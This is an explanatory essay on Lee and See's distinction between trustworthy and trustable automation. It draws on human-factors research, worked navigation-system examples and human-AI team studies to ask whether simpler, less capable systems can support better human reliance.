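# Trustworthy and trustable automation: can simpler, less capable systems support appropriate reliance?

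## What is the difference between trustworthy and trustable automation?

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include aircraft autopilots, chemical plant controllers, credit-scoring programs and today's AI systems. Many of these systems share their work with a person who can follow the output, check it or set it aside, so the result depends on that person's choices as well as on the machine. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have found that people both follow systems that are failing and ignore systems that would help them.

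In their review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, whose behavior lets people trust it to the right degree, so that they use it where it works and not where it doesn't. Improving one quality can harm the other, because the methods that perform best are sometimes very hard to understand. Lee and See therefore suggested, without testing the idea, that a simpler, less capable system might be the better choice in some circumstances.

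### Trust and reliance

A car navigation system can serve as the example throughout. It selects data (satellite signals, a map, traffic reports), transforms them into a position and expected travel times, and decides on a route. The driver still steers, and at each junction can take the proposed turn or a different one.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver with a flight to catch in a strange city needs trust more than one with a free afternoon on a familiar road, because the first driver cannot check the route in advance and could miss the flight if it is wrong. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case taking the proposed turn. Lee and See link trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes,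 attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Other researchers define trust as an intention or an act. The definition that Lee and See found to be the most widely used is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while some authors equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See separate the attitude from the act because trust alone does not determine whether someone uses a machine. The driver may trust the device but have no time to type in the address. Confidence in one's own ability also affects use. In a navigation aid study that Lee and See describe, the aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

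Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse, following Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as when the driver follows the device onto a closed mountain road. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when the driver ignores a correct warning of a traffic jam. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers in this way and gave up much of their benefit.

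Appropriate reliance means relying on a system where it does better than the alternative and not where it does worse. Whether reliance is appropriate therefore depends on the alternative as well as the system. A navigation system that picks a poor route on one trip in five may well be worth relying on in a strange city, but not in the driver's home town, where the driver picks a poor route on one trip in twenty. Reliance also comes in degrees, since a driver can follow the device while checking the road signs. Lee and See acknowledge this and treat reliance as an on-off choice only to simplify the discussion.

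### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Three measures describe how well a person's trust matches a machine's abilities. For example, the navigation system might find a good route on 95 of 100 trips at home, where its map is up to date, and on 60 of 100 abroad, where its map is old. The driver's trust, on the same scale, might be 80 at home and 75 abroad.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. The driver trusts the device 15 points too little at home and 15 points too much abroad. Lee and See call the first condition distrust, which may lead to disuse, and the second overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Averaged over the two places, trust and capability are both 77.5, so the average hides both errors and makes calibration look perfect.

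The driver's trust lacks resolution, which is how precisely trust changes with capability. At the border, capability fell by 35 points but trust fell by only 5. An average can completely hide this mismatch, so a survey in which users' overall confidence equals a system's overall accuracy is weak evidence that they rely on it well.

Specificity is how well trust distinguishes between a system's functions and between situations. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the device's routes more than its traffic warnings if the warnings are less reliable. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts the device less when entering a new housing estate that the map does not show, and more again when leaving. People can make such distinctions to some extent. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar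 but independent controllers.

The example puts trust and capability on the same scale for convenience, as does the diagram in which Lee and See plot trust against capability. A rating of trust and a percentage of good routes have no natural unit in common, so overtrust is harder to measure than to define.

### The trade-off in Lee and See's words

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy from trustable automation near the end of their review, when they turn to design. They assume that nobody can build completely reliable automation, because designers make errors, maintenance goes wrong and the world varies unexpectedly. People will therefore always face some failures, and it matters whether they know when to stop relying on the automation. Trustable automation supports this adaptive reliance by helping people develop well-calibrated trust with high resolution and high specificity. When this works,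 the person and the automation together can outperform either one alone.

Efficient and reliable performance sometimes requires very complex algorithms, which can be extremely hard to understand. Lee and See write that, to the extent that performance depends on appropriate trust, there may be cases in which "making automation simpler but less capable outweighs the benefits" of a more complex and trustworthy but less trustable design.

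This sentence is cautious, and its argument for simplicity applies only when a system's performance depends on appropriate trust. It does not apply to a system that runs without anyone deciding whether to rely on it. Lee and See do not say which circumstances they have in mind, or how much capability a designer should be ready to give up. They list the idea among open research issues and offer no experiment or model in support. They conclude only that the trade-off, and the degree to which interface design and training can reduce it, "merit investigation".

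Trustable does not mean trusted. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, and their review includes several ways of raising trust without making it more accurate. In one study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, although readers could not tell from the photograph whether the article was right.

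"Trustworthy" is the harder word because it has both a narrow and a broad meaning. Lee and See use it narrowly, and they label the capability axis of their diagram "trustworthiness". Policy documents on AI often use it for everything that makes a system deserve trust, including transparency. In that broader sense, an accurate but inscrutable system is not fully trustworthy, and the conflict that Lee and See describe is between two parts of trustworthiness, accuracy and transparency. The conflict is the same in either usage, but a reader who applies the broad meaning to Lee and See's sentence will find it close to a contradiction, since a system could hardly become more trustworthy by becoming harder to understand.

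### What people need to know about a machine

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, such as how often a navigation system's predicted arrival times were right last month. Process is how the automation works and whether that suits the situation. The navigation system might add up the usual travel time on every stretch of road and choose the route with the smallest total. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and for what range of uses. If they built the navigation system for cars, a lorry driver should not expect it to avoid low bridges. The scheme resembles one from research on trust between people, which uses ability, integrity and benevolence, but a machine has no intentions of its own, so information about its purpose is about its designers.

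People also reason from one kind of information to another, and knowing the process helps them predict performance in new conditions. A driver who knows that the device uses the usual travel times can work out that it will do badly on the day of a city marathon, even if the device has never been used during one. A record of past arrival times doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers only the conditions under which it was collected. Lee and See add that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. A new user has no history of performance to go on and may have only the statement of purpose. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

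On this account, designers can make automation trustable by simplifying its algorithms or by revealing more clearly how they operate. The makers of the navigation system could replace its program with a plain rule, such as keeping to main roads wherever they exist. Or they could keep the program and show the driver the two best routes, the expected time for each and the age of the traffic data. Lee and See give seven recommendations for making automation trustable. One is to simplify it. Others include showing past performance, showing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand, explaining the automation's purpose and training users.

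Only simplification risks making the system less capable, so the case for a less capable system depends on how far the second route falls short. Experiments are needed to measure that shortfall.

### Two earlier versions of the idea

Two decades earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had reached a related conclusion in *Ironies of Automation* by considering control rooms. She wrote mainly about process plants where designers have automated normal running and left a person to watch for trouble. One difficulty with this job is staying attentive. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down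 readings without taking them in.

A second difficulty is that even a perfectly attentive operator would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If they can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than a person could, considers more dimensions and applies more accurate criteria, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which decisions to accept.

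Her remedy applies when the operator has to monitor the details of the computer's decisions. The computer must then use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the operator can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its sequence of decisions to find where the disagreement begins.

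Lee and See later described much the same trade-off, but Bainbridge is less concerned with the operator's attitude to the machine than with whether the operator can check it at all. Her condition about rate has no counterpart in their passage, and it is demanding, since nobody can follow even a very simple rule when a computer applies it a thousand times a second. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response rather than a slower or plainer method. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. She also reports a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. People who are able to check a machine may therefore end up duplicating its work.

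The same problem appeared in business as disuse. Operations research applies mathematical models to practical decisions such as how much to spend on advertising, and by the late 1960s it had produced many models that managers practically never used. John Little (1970), in *Models and Managers*, proposed what he called a decision calculus, a set of numerical procedures for processing data and judgements to assist a manager's decisions. It had to meet six requirements:

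- simple, meaning easy to understand;
- robust, meaning that it is hard to get absurd answers from it;
- easy to control, so that the user knows which inputs would produce a desired output;
- adaptive, so that new information can change it;
- as complete as possible;
- easy to communicate with, so that the user can quickly change the inputs and understand the outputs.

In *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, Little (2004) recalled that managers tended to reject models whose workings they did not understand and to fall back on very simple mental models that often used one variable at a time. Practitioners quoted in *Decision-Analytic Approaches to Operational Decision Making* (2013) met a similar reaction, but those managers distrusted the outputs because they did not understand the inputs.

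Making a model more complete makes it harder to keep simple, so Little left out the unimportant issues and kept the important ones, even when the only available number was the manager's own estimate. A decision calculus may therefore be simpler than a sophisticated model but include more of what matters, because the sophisticated model omits whatever no one has measured. It is less certain that a decision calculus improves decisions. Little cites two field experiments and one laboratory study in which models with judgemental estimates led to better decisions. He also cites two sets of laboratory experiments by another team in which people who used such a model made no better decisions, and on average made worse ones. These studies tested the estimates, not the simplicity, but they suggest that a model is not necessarily valuable to managers just because they accept it.

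Little also prints an email from Marshall Fisher, who had built models for logistics and scheduling. Fisher distinguished fully automated models from those that run under a manager's direction. The fully automated ones, which included programs that scheduled deliveries overnight and set reorder points for millions of items in shops, needed a very accurate model and a powerful algorithm, but could run as black boxes after a period of validation. For models that managers directed, he had found that simplicity and transparency beat complex optimisation every time. Most of his failures had come from giving managers sophisticated black boxes whose recommendations they would not carry out. This is one practitioner's recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it closely fits the condition in Lee and See's sentence, since Fisher favoured simplicity only where someone had to decide whether to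 rely on the model.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Lee and See use "simpler" mainly to describe the automation's algorithms. Bainbridge asks for methods that an operator can follow at the speed of the plant, and Little asks for a model that its user finds easy to understand. These demands differ from one another, and none of them is the same as low capability, which Lee and See pair with simplicity in the phrase "simpler but less capable."

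| Property | Meaning | A navigation system that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | A person can state the method and follow its steps | It always chooses the route with the fewest kilometres |
| Simple behaviour | A person can foresee what the system will do and where it will go wrong | It is dependable on motorways and poor in old town centres, every time |
| Simple interface | The user sees few controls and few outputs | It shows a single arrow |
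| Low capability | The system handles fewer cases, or handles them less well | It runs on a ten-year-old map |

A simple algorithm can produce complex behaviour. A rule that picks the route with the fewest kilometres fits in one line, but its output depends on the lengths of thousands of streets, so it will often surprise a driver by choosing an alley. Conversely, a program too complex for any driver to follow may fail only in old town centres, a pattern drivers can learn in a week. Some of the evidence in Lee and See's review concerns this kind of predictability. A small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

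A simple interface is a more doubtful benefit. The single arrow on the driver's screen, for example, looks the same when the map is wrong. Little points out that a manager's dialogue with a model can look simple even when large databases and elaborate statistics lie behind it. He also observes that when suppliers build models into the figures they sell, managers tend not to realise the models are there and call the results data, so they can hardly judge when to rely on a model. Bainbridge similarly warns that in control rooms, a display that is ideal in normal conditions may conceal an abnormal condition as it develops, and that an automatic controller can mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

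Low capability has no benefit by itself. The ten-year-old map makes the device worse without making it easier to understand. A simple algorithm can still be capable. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes short decision rules that performed as well as a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

The trade-off in Lee and See's sentence therefore arises only when the simpler algorithm is less capable but makes the system's behaviour easier to foresee. If the simpler algorithm is just as capable, the designer has no reason to hesitate over using it. If it is less capable and the behaviour is still as hard to foresee, the designer has given up capability without helping the user judge when to rely on the system. How much the user has to understand depends on the job. A driver at a junction needs to know where the device tends to go wrong, but not why.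 An operator who has to find the step at which a computer's reasoning departed from his own needs to understand the method itself, and it has to run slowly enough for him to follow.

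## How can a less capable system lead to better results?

When a simpler algorithm is also less capable, any improvement in results has to come from the way people use it. Drivers choose on which trips to switch the navigation on, and then choose at each junction whether to take the proposed turn. For either choice, a short calculation shows that the less capable system can lead to better results, and how much better drivers must choose for that to happen.

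### When the user chooses the tasks

Developers usually measure an AI model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. That suits a program with a single job, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. But people put all sorts of questions to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and they choose the questions partly by what they believe it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore proposed a measure that takes the user's choice into account. They define a model's human-deployed performance as

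Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x|f) is the probability that a person using f asks question x, which may differ between models. The sum is the proportion of correct answers among the questions people put to the model. A benchmark score has the same form, but with a fixed distribution p(x) in place of h(x|f).

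Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another answers correctly, and some others too. It must score at least as high on any fixed set of questions. But it may score lower in use, because its extra successes can encourage people to ask it questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair, provided neither model is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of use in which the less capable model scores higher. The proof shows only that such a pattern exists, and people may never behave that way.

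Their own example makes the behavior plausible. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The other also answers questions on multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A student has 100 questions, of which 60 are on arithmetic, 25 on single-variable calculus and 15 on multivariable calculus. The student soon sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it those 60 questions and gets 60 correct answers, a score of 1. After watching the second model solve a multivariable problem, the student assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 75 right, a score of 0.75.

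This measure favors the weaker model because it ignores the 40 questions the student held back. The stronger model produced 15 more correct answers. Which model is better for the student depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on what happens to the 40 questions. If the student leaves them blank, the weaker model is better only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.6 times the reward for a right one. If the student works them out by hand, the weaker model leads to more correct answers as long as the student gets more than 15 of the 40 right. A good student who gets 30 right would finish with 90 correct answers, compared with 75 from the stronger model.

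The loss comes from the student's mistaken inference, since a student who knew about the stronger model's gap could take 75 correct answers from it and do the other 25 questions alone. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer how a model will answer new questions from the answers they have seen. To measure it, they ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision, so they concentrated on pairs likely to produce one. They then trained a small language model to predict the revisions and used it to simulate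 what people would believe about eight larger models.

The researchers scored how well these simulated beliefs matched each model's successes and failures, with an adjustable penalty for confidence in wrong answers. For a user who needed to be 50% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 0.466. GPT-4 still led when the user needed to be 90% sure. At 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379.

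That reversal is modest evidence. The gap is 0.013, at a setting where the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong, which is roughly 60% for all eight models. Respondents judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas regular users see hundreds, and nobody in the study relied on a model for anything. The ranking also covers only models available by early 2024. The survey better supports the first step of the argument, that people expect success on one question to carry over to another when it doesn't. For instance, respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that the model could do a basic sum, but Llama-2 70B, one of the eight models, got the economics question right and the sum wrong.

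### When the user checks each output

Other users can't choose which tasks the system handles, only which of its outputs to replace. For example, a delivery driver may have the navigation on for every trip. Let *a* be the share of trips on which it proposes a good route, and let the joint performance T be the share of trips made on a good route. If the driver always follows the navigation, T equals *a*. Overrides raise T when they replace a bad route with a good one and lower it when they replace a good route with a bad one.

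Bad routes make up 1 − a of the total. The driver rejects a share d of them and then finds a good route a share h of the time, which adds (1 − a)·d·h. The driver also rejects a share f of the good routes by mistake, and replaces them with equally good ones only a share h′ of the time, which takes away a·f·(1 − h′). Hence

T = a + (1 − a)·d·h − a·f·(1 − h′)

Here f and h have different meanings from those in the previous formula. The driver's accuracy needs two symbols because the trips the device gets wrong may be harder or easier for a person than the trips it gets right. If drivers never override the device, T equals a, and the more accurate system always gives better results.

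Suppose a simple device proposes a good route on 85% of trips and a complex one does so on 92%. Assume that the driver never overrides the complex device, because the driver can't tell which of its routes are bad, so its T is 0.92. With the simple device, the driver rejects only bad routes (f = 0) and finds a good replacement 80% of the time (h = 0.8). Then T = 0.85 + 0.12d, so the simple device does better only if the driver catches more than about 58% of its bad routes (d > 0.58).

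| Device | Bad routes rejected (d) | Good routes rejected (f) | Trips on a good route (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Simple | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Simple | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Simple | 0.9 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Simple | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simple | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9155 |
| Complex | 0.3 | 0 | 0.939 |

Even a driver who catches every bad route from the simple device ends up on a good route on only 97% of trips, because some of the replacements are bad too. Once the complex device is right on more than 97% of trips, the simple one cannot produce better results, however predictable it is.

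Needless overrides can quickly erase the simpler device's advantage. Suppose the driver catches 90% of the bad routes but also rejects 10% of the good ones, and finds a good replacement for half of those (h′ = 0.5). T falls from 0.958 to 0.9155, and the complex device again gives better results. To keep the advantage, the driver could reject only about 9% of the good routes. The limit is this low because the simpler device proposes more than five good routes for every bad one, so 10% of the good routes is 8.5 trips in every 100, while 90% of the bad ones is 13.5.

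How often people follow a system is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and whose users follow it in 66.7% of cases. The users can reach 100% accuracy if they override only its wrong recommendations, but their accuracy falls to 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

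The driving example also favors the simple device because it assumes that the driver never catches the complex device's errors. If the driver caught the same share of bad routes from both devices, with no needless overrides, the complex device would give better results at every value of d. If the driver catches 30% of the complex device's bad routes, the simple device gives better results only when d is more than 0.74, and if the driver catches 78%, it cannot do so at any value of d. Lee and See's suggestion therefore requires the simple system's errors to be much easier to spot, and whether they are is an empirical question.

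Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, derived a related limit on combining judgements. They consider agents who give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events an agent calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it practically always defers to the same agent. The theorem suggests one arrangement with guarantees, in which one agent corrects only the other's obvious errors. A driver who overrides the device only when it proposes a plainly closed road comes close to this arrangement, and to f = 0.

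### Why the best system alone may not make the best team

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied a version of this problem in alarm systems, such as those in power plants and on flight decks. An automatic monitor raises an alarm, and a human operator then examines the data and confirms or dismisses it. Lowering the monitor's alarm threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance for the monitor by itself.

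Sorkin and Woods treated the monitor and the operator as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly coincide. Using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, they showed that the usual threshold does not give the best performance for the pair. The result depends on how the operator responds to alarms, and therefore on the operator's workload. A threshold that makes sense for the monitor alone might produce so many false alarms that a busy operator cannot check any of them properly. This is similar to Lee and See's suggestion but not the same, because changing the threshold affects neither how well the monitor tells faults from normal running nor how hard it is to understand.

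Training an AI for the team can mean sacrificing some of its accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a user who receives a recommendation with a confidence level and either accepts it or solves the case unaided. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and the effort of solving a case subtracts λ points. A rational user who solves cases with accuracy *a* should accept whenever the confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a user who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.75. Below it the user ignores the recommendation, so the AI's accuracy on those cases does not help the team.

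A constructed example shows how a less accurate AI can produce a better team result. Of 100 cases, one AI is 95% confident on 50 and 70% confident on the rest. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 82.5 right on average. A second AI is 95% confident on 70 cases and guesses between two answers on the other 30, so it gets 81.5 right. The user accepts the recommendations made at 95% confidence, each worth 0.9 points, and solves the remaining cases, each worth 0.5. The team averages 0.70 points per case with the first AI and 0.78 with the second. The whole gain comes from saved effort, because the user solves 30 cases instead of 50. The second team makes slightly more mistakes, 3.5 against 2.5.

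Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the expected score of a human-AI team instead of the classifiers' own accuracy. On a dataset they built to illustrate the idea, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.693 while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the new training mostly raised the expected score, which they calculated from the classifier's own confidence. But when they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the team's score fell on all four. They also used simulated users, who were perfectly rational and took the classifier's stated confidence at face value. The study therefore shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but it gives little reason to think a designer would gain by making an AI less accurate.

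Its results also include cases where the best choice may be to use no AI. On one of the credit datasets and the reoffending dataset, the most accurate linear classifiers were right about 73% and 67% of the time, yet the team's expected score was slightly below the 0.5 points that a perfectly accurate user would earn by solving every case alone.

Systems designed to work with a partner have had clearer success. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes chess programs built to account for a weaker partner's limitations. In cooperative variants of chess, they outperformed a state-of-the-art engine as partners, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were chess engines rather than people. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines a model that tends to agree with human judgement, which helps to keep people's trust, with one that complements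 that judgement. It reports team accuracy up to 9% higher than with an AI optimised only for its own accuracy, although both models were less accurate than that AI.

In both projects, the designers accepted lower standalone performance in return for a better fit with the partner. A simpler algorithm is only one possible way of getting that fit, and neither project is an argument for simplicity. An ensemble that switches between two models is more complicated than a single model, and a chess program that allows for its partner's mistakes has more to take into account than one that only looks for the best move.

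### Do people's overrides help?

The simple device in the driving example gives better results only because the driver improves on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest test of whether people do this. The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

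Results varied widely, depending largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, so the team did worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own opinion.

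These figures compare each team with its own stronger member, and a weaker AI lowers that standard. The split is therefore not a good argument for weaker AI, even though people are more likely to improve on a weaker system. Compared with people working alone, the teams gained more when the AI was the stronger party. The split also comes from comparing different experiments and tasks, so it cannot show what would happen if a designer weakened the AI for one particular task.

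Most of the AI systems in those experiments made predictions rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Their October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimate of this shortfall uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the finished process. They also left out experiments with rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the analysis cannot show whether people are better at overriding those.

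Separating helpful from harmful overrides shows where the loss arises. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten datasets, on tasks that include diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting reoffending. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their first judgement, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted a correct one.

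These figures, combined with how often each kind of disagreement occurred, imply that people overrode about 45% of the AI's wrong outputs and 18% of its right ones. Each task had two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always produced the right answer (h = 1) and overriding a right one always produced a mistake (h′ = 0). The formula gives a joint performance of roughly 0.735, below the AI's 0.77. These rates would fall well short in the driving example, where the simple device needed a d of at least 0.58 even without needless overrides.

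Berger and colleagues improved the results without changing the AI, by having a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person break the tie if they disagreed. In the researchers' simulations, this procedure did better than the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases. When users override the AI badly, a designer can sometimes change the procedure instead of choosing a less capable system.

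People can sometimes improve on the results of a stronger AI. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams got 81.7% of answers right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI in each team and little more than a third for the people alone. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses that people had seen. Overriding the AI so rarely limits the damage from needless overrides, but people in this study could also choose between two AI answers, which drivers with a single navigation system cannot do.

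*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares, in theory and with data, a stronger and a weaker system used by similar people, which these averages do not. In its theory, people combine the AI's evidence with their own instead of accepting or rejecting its answer. If the person and the AI rely on the same clues, a person who treats the AI as an independent source counts those clues twice, and a more capable AI can then make the person less accurate.

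The effect is small, at least for typical values in their model. If a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its clues, improving the AI's accuracy from 59% to 65% lowers the team's accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%. Improving the AI beyond 65% raises the team's accuracy again. Double counting may therefore be a reason to withhold a weak AI, but there is little reason to make a good AI less accurate because of it.

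The data come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers in Kong and colleagues' sample answered each question alone and then again after seeing a response from one of two language models. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and its users were right 85.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, was right 78.7% of the time alone, and its users were right 79.5% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy gap narrowed from 9.7 percentage points between the models alone to 5.6 between their users, but GPT-4o's users still did better.

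In a study by Kong and colleagues, users who disagreed with GPT-4o took its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real users, perhaps because users could read the model's response and judge its reasoning. Llama was the weaker model, but users could not follow the inner workings of either, so the experiment did not test a system that was both less capable and easier to understand.

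## Does greater capability make a system harder to predict?

In the driving example, the simple device proposed more bad routes than the complex one, but the driver could recognise most of them. No experiment described so far has tested such a pair. If more capable systems are generally harder to predict, pairs like this should be common, and designers will often face the choice that Lee and See described. Otherwise, a weaker system will usually be no easier to predict.

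The older argument that greater capability makes automation harder to predict comes from cockpits, ships and control rooms, where operators lost track of what automation was doing as it gained abilities. Results from current AI models are more mixed, partly because the tests measure something slightly different. Lee and See's suggestion works only if the person using a system can foresee where it will fail. Researchers who test AI models more often check whether a model gives the same result twice or reports its own confidence accurately, but a model can do both and still surprise its user.

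### Modes, context and adaptation

Designers often extend automation by adding modes, which are settings that change the rules a machine follows. A navigation system with a single mode always looks for the quickest route. A system with four modes (quickest, shortest, no tolls, least fuel) suits more drivers, but the driver has to know which mode is on to foresee the next turn. If only the driver switches modes, a glance at the screen is enough. If the device also switches by itself, for instance to save fuel when the tank is low, the driver can know every rule and still be wrong about which one applies. Four modes allow twelve switches from one mode to another, and ten modes allow ninety, so the number of things to learn can grow much faster than the number of functions.

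Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots worked with flight-deck computers in the 1990s, wrote of "automation surprises", in which the automation does something its crew did not expect. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See cite as a failure to intervene, shows how a hidden change of mode can produce one at sea:

1. Soon after the ship left Bermuda in June 1995, the cable to the antenna of its satellite receiver came loose.
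2. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed and takes no account of drift caused by wind and current.
3. It marked the change with a few small letters on its display and went on sending out positions as before.
4. The autopilot did not distinguish these estimates from satellite fixes, and steered by them.
5. The officers plotted positions from the same receiver, so their checks agreed with the autopilot.
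6. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers believed it to be.

Dead reckoning was an extra capability that was useful during a short loss of signal. Without it, the receiver would have had no position to show, which an officer could hardly have missed. The fallback caused harm because the display barely distinguished it from the normal mode. A loud alarm would have removed most of the surprise without removing the capability.

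Capable systems also tend to use more information about their surroundings. A navigation system with only a fixed map would send a driver the same way every Monday. One that uses live traffic data may send the driver along the river one Monday and through the town centre the next. Both choices may be good, but the driver can't predict them without the same data.

Making an agent more adaptable can also make it less predictable to its partners, as Gary Klein and colleagues argued in a 2004 discussion of what automation would need to work as a member of a team. For example, a driver may have learned to ignore the device near the school at four o'clock, but that knowledge is no longer useful if the device has since learned to avoid the school.

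*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how an update can make an AI system more accurate but the human-AI team less so, because the system's new errors clash with what users have learned. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and its user recognizes the other 100 and handles them correctly. An update fixes 70 of those errors but introduces 40 new ones, so the system now gets 930 right. Until the user notices the change, the 40 new errors go through, and the team's score falls from 1,000 to 960. The updated system may be no harder to learn than the old one, but the user has to relearn where it fails after each such update.

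### Small erratic faults and large steady ones

These mechanisms matter only if an unpredictable machine is worse for its operator than one that is merely poor. The classic evidence comes from *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), which reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated process-control plant. That paper and later work by Moray and colleagues (2000) are the usual sources for the finding, mentioned earlier, that small unpredictable faults hurt trust more than large constant ones.

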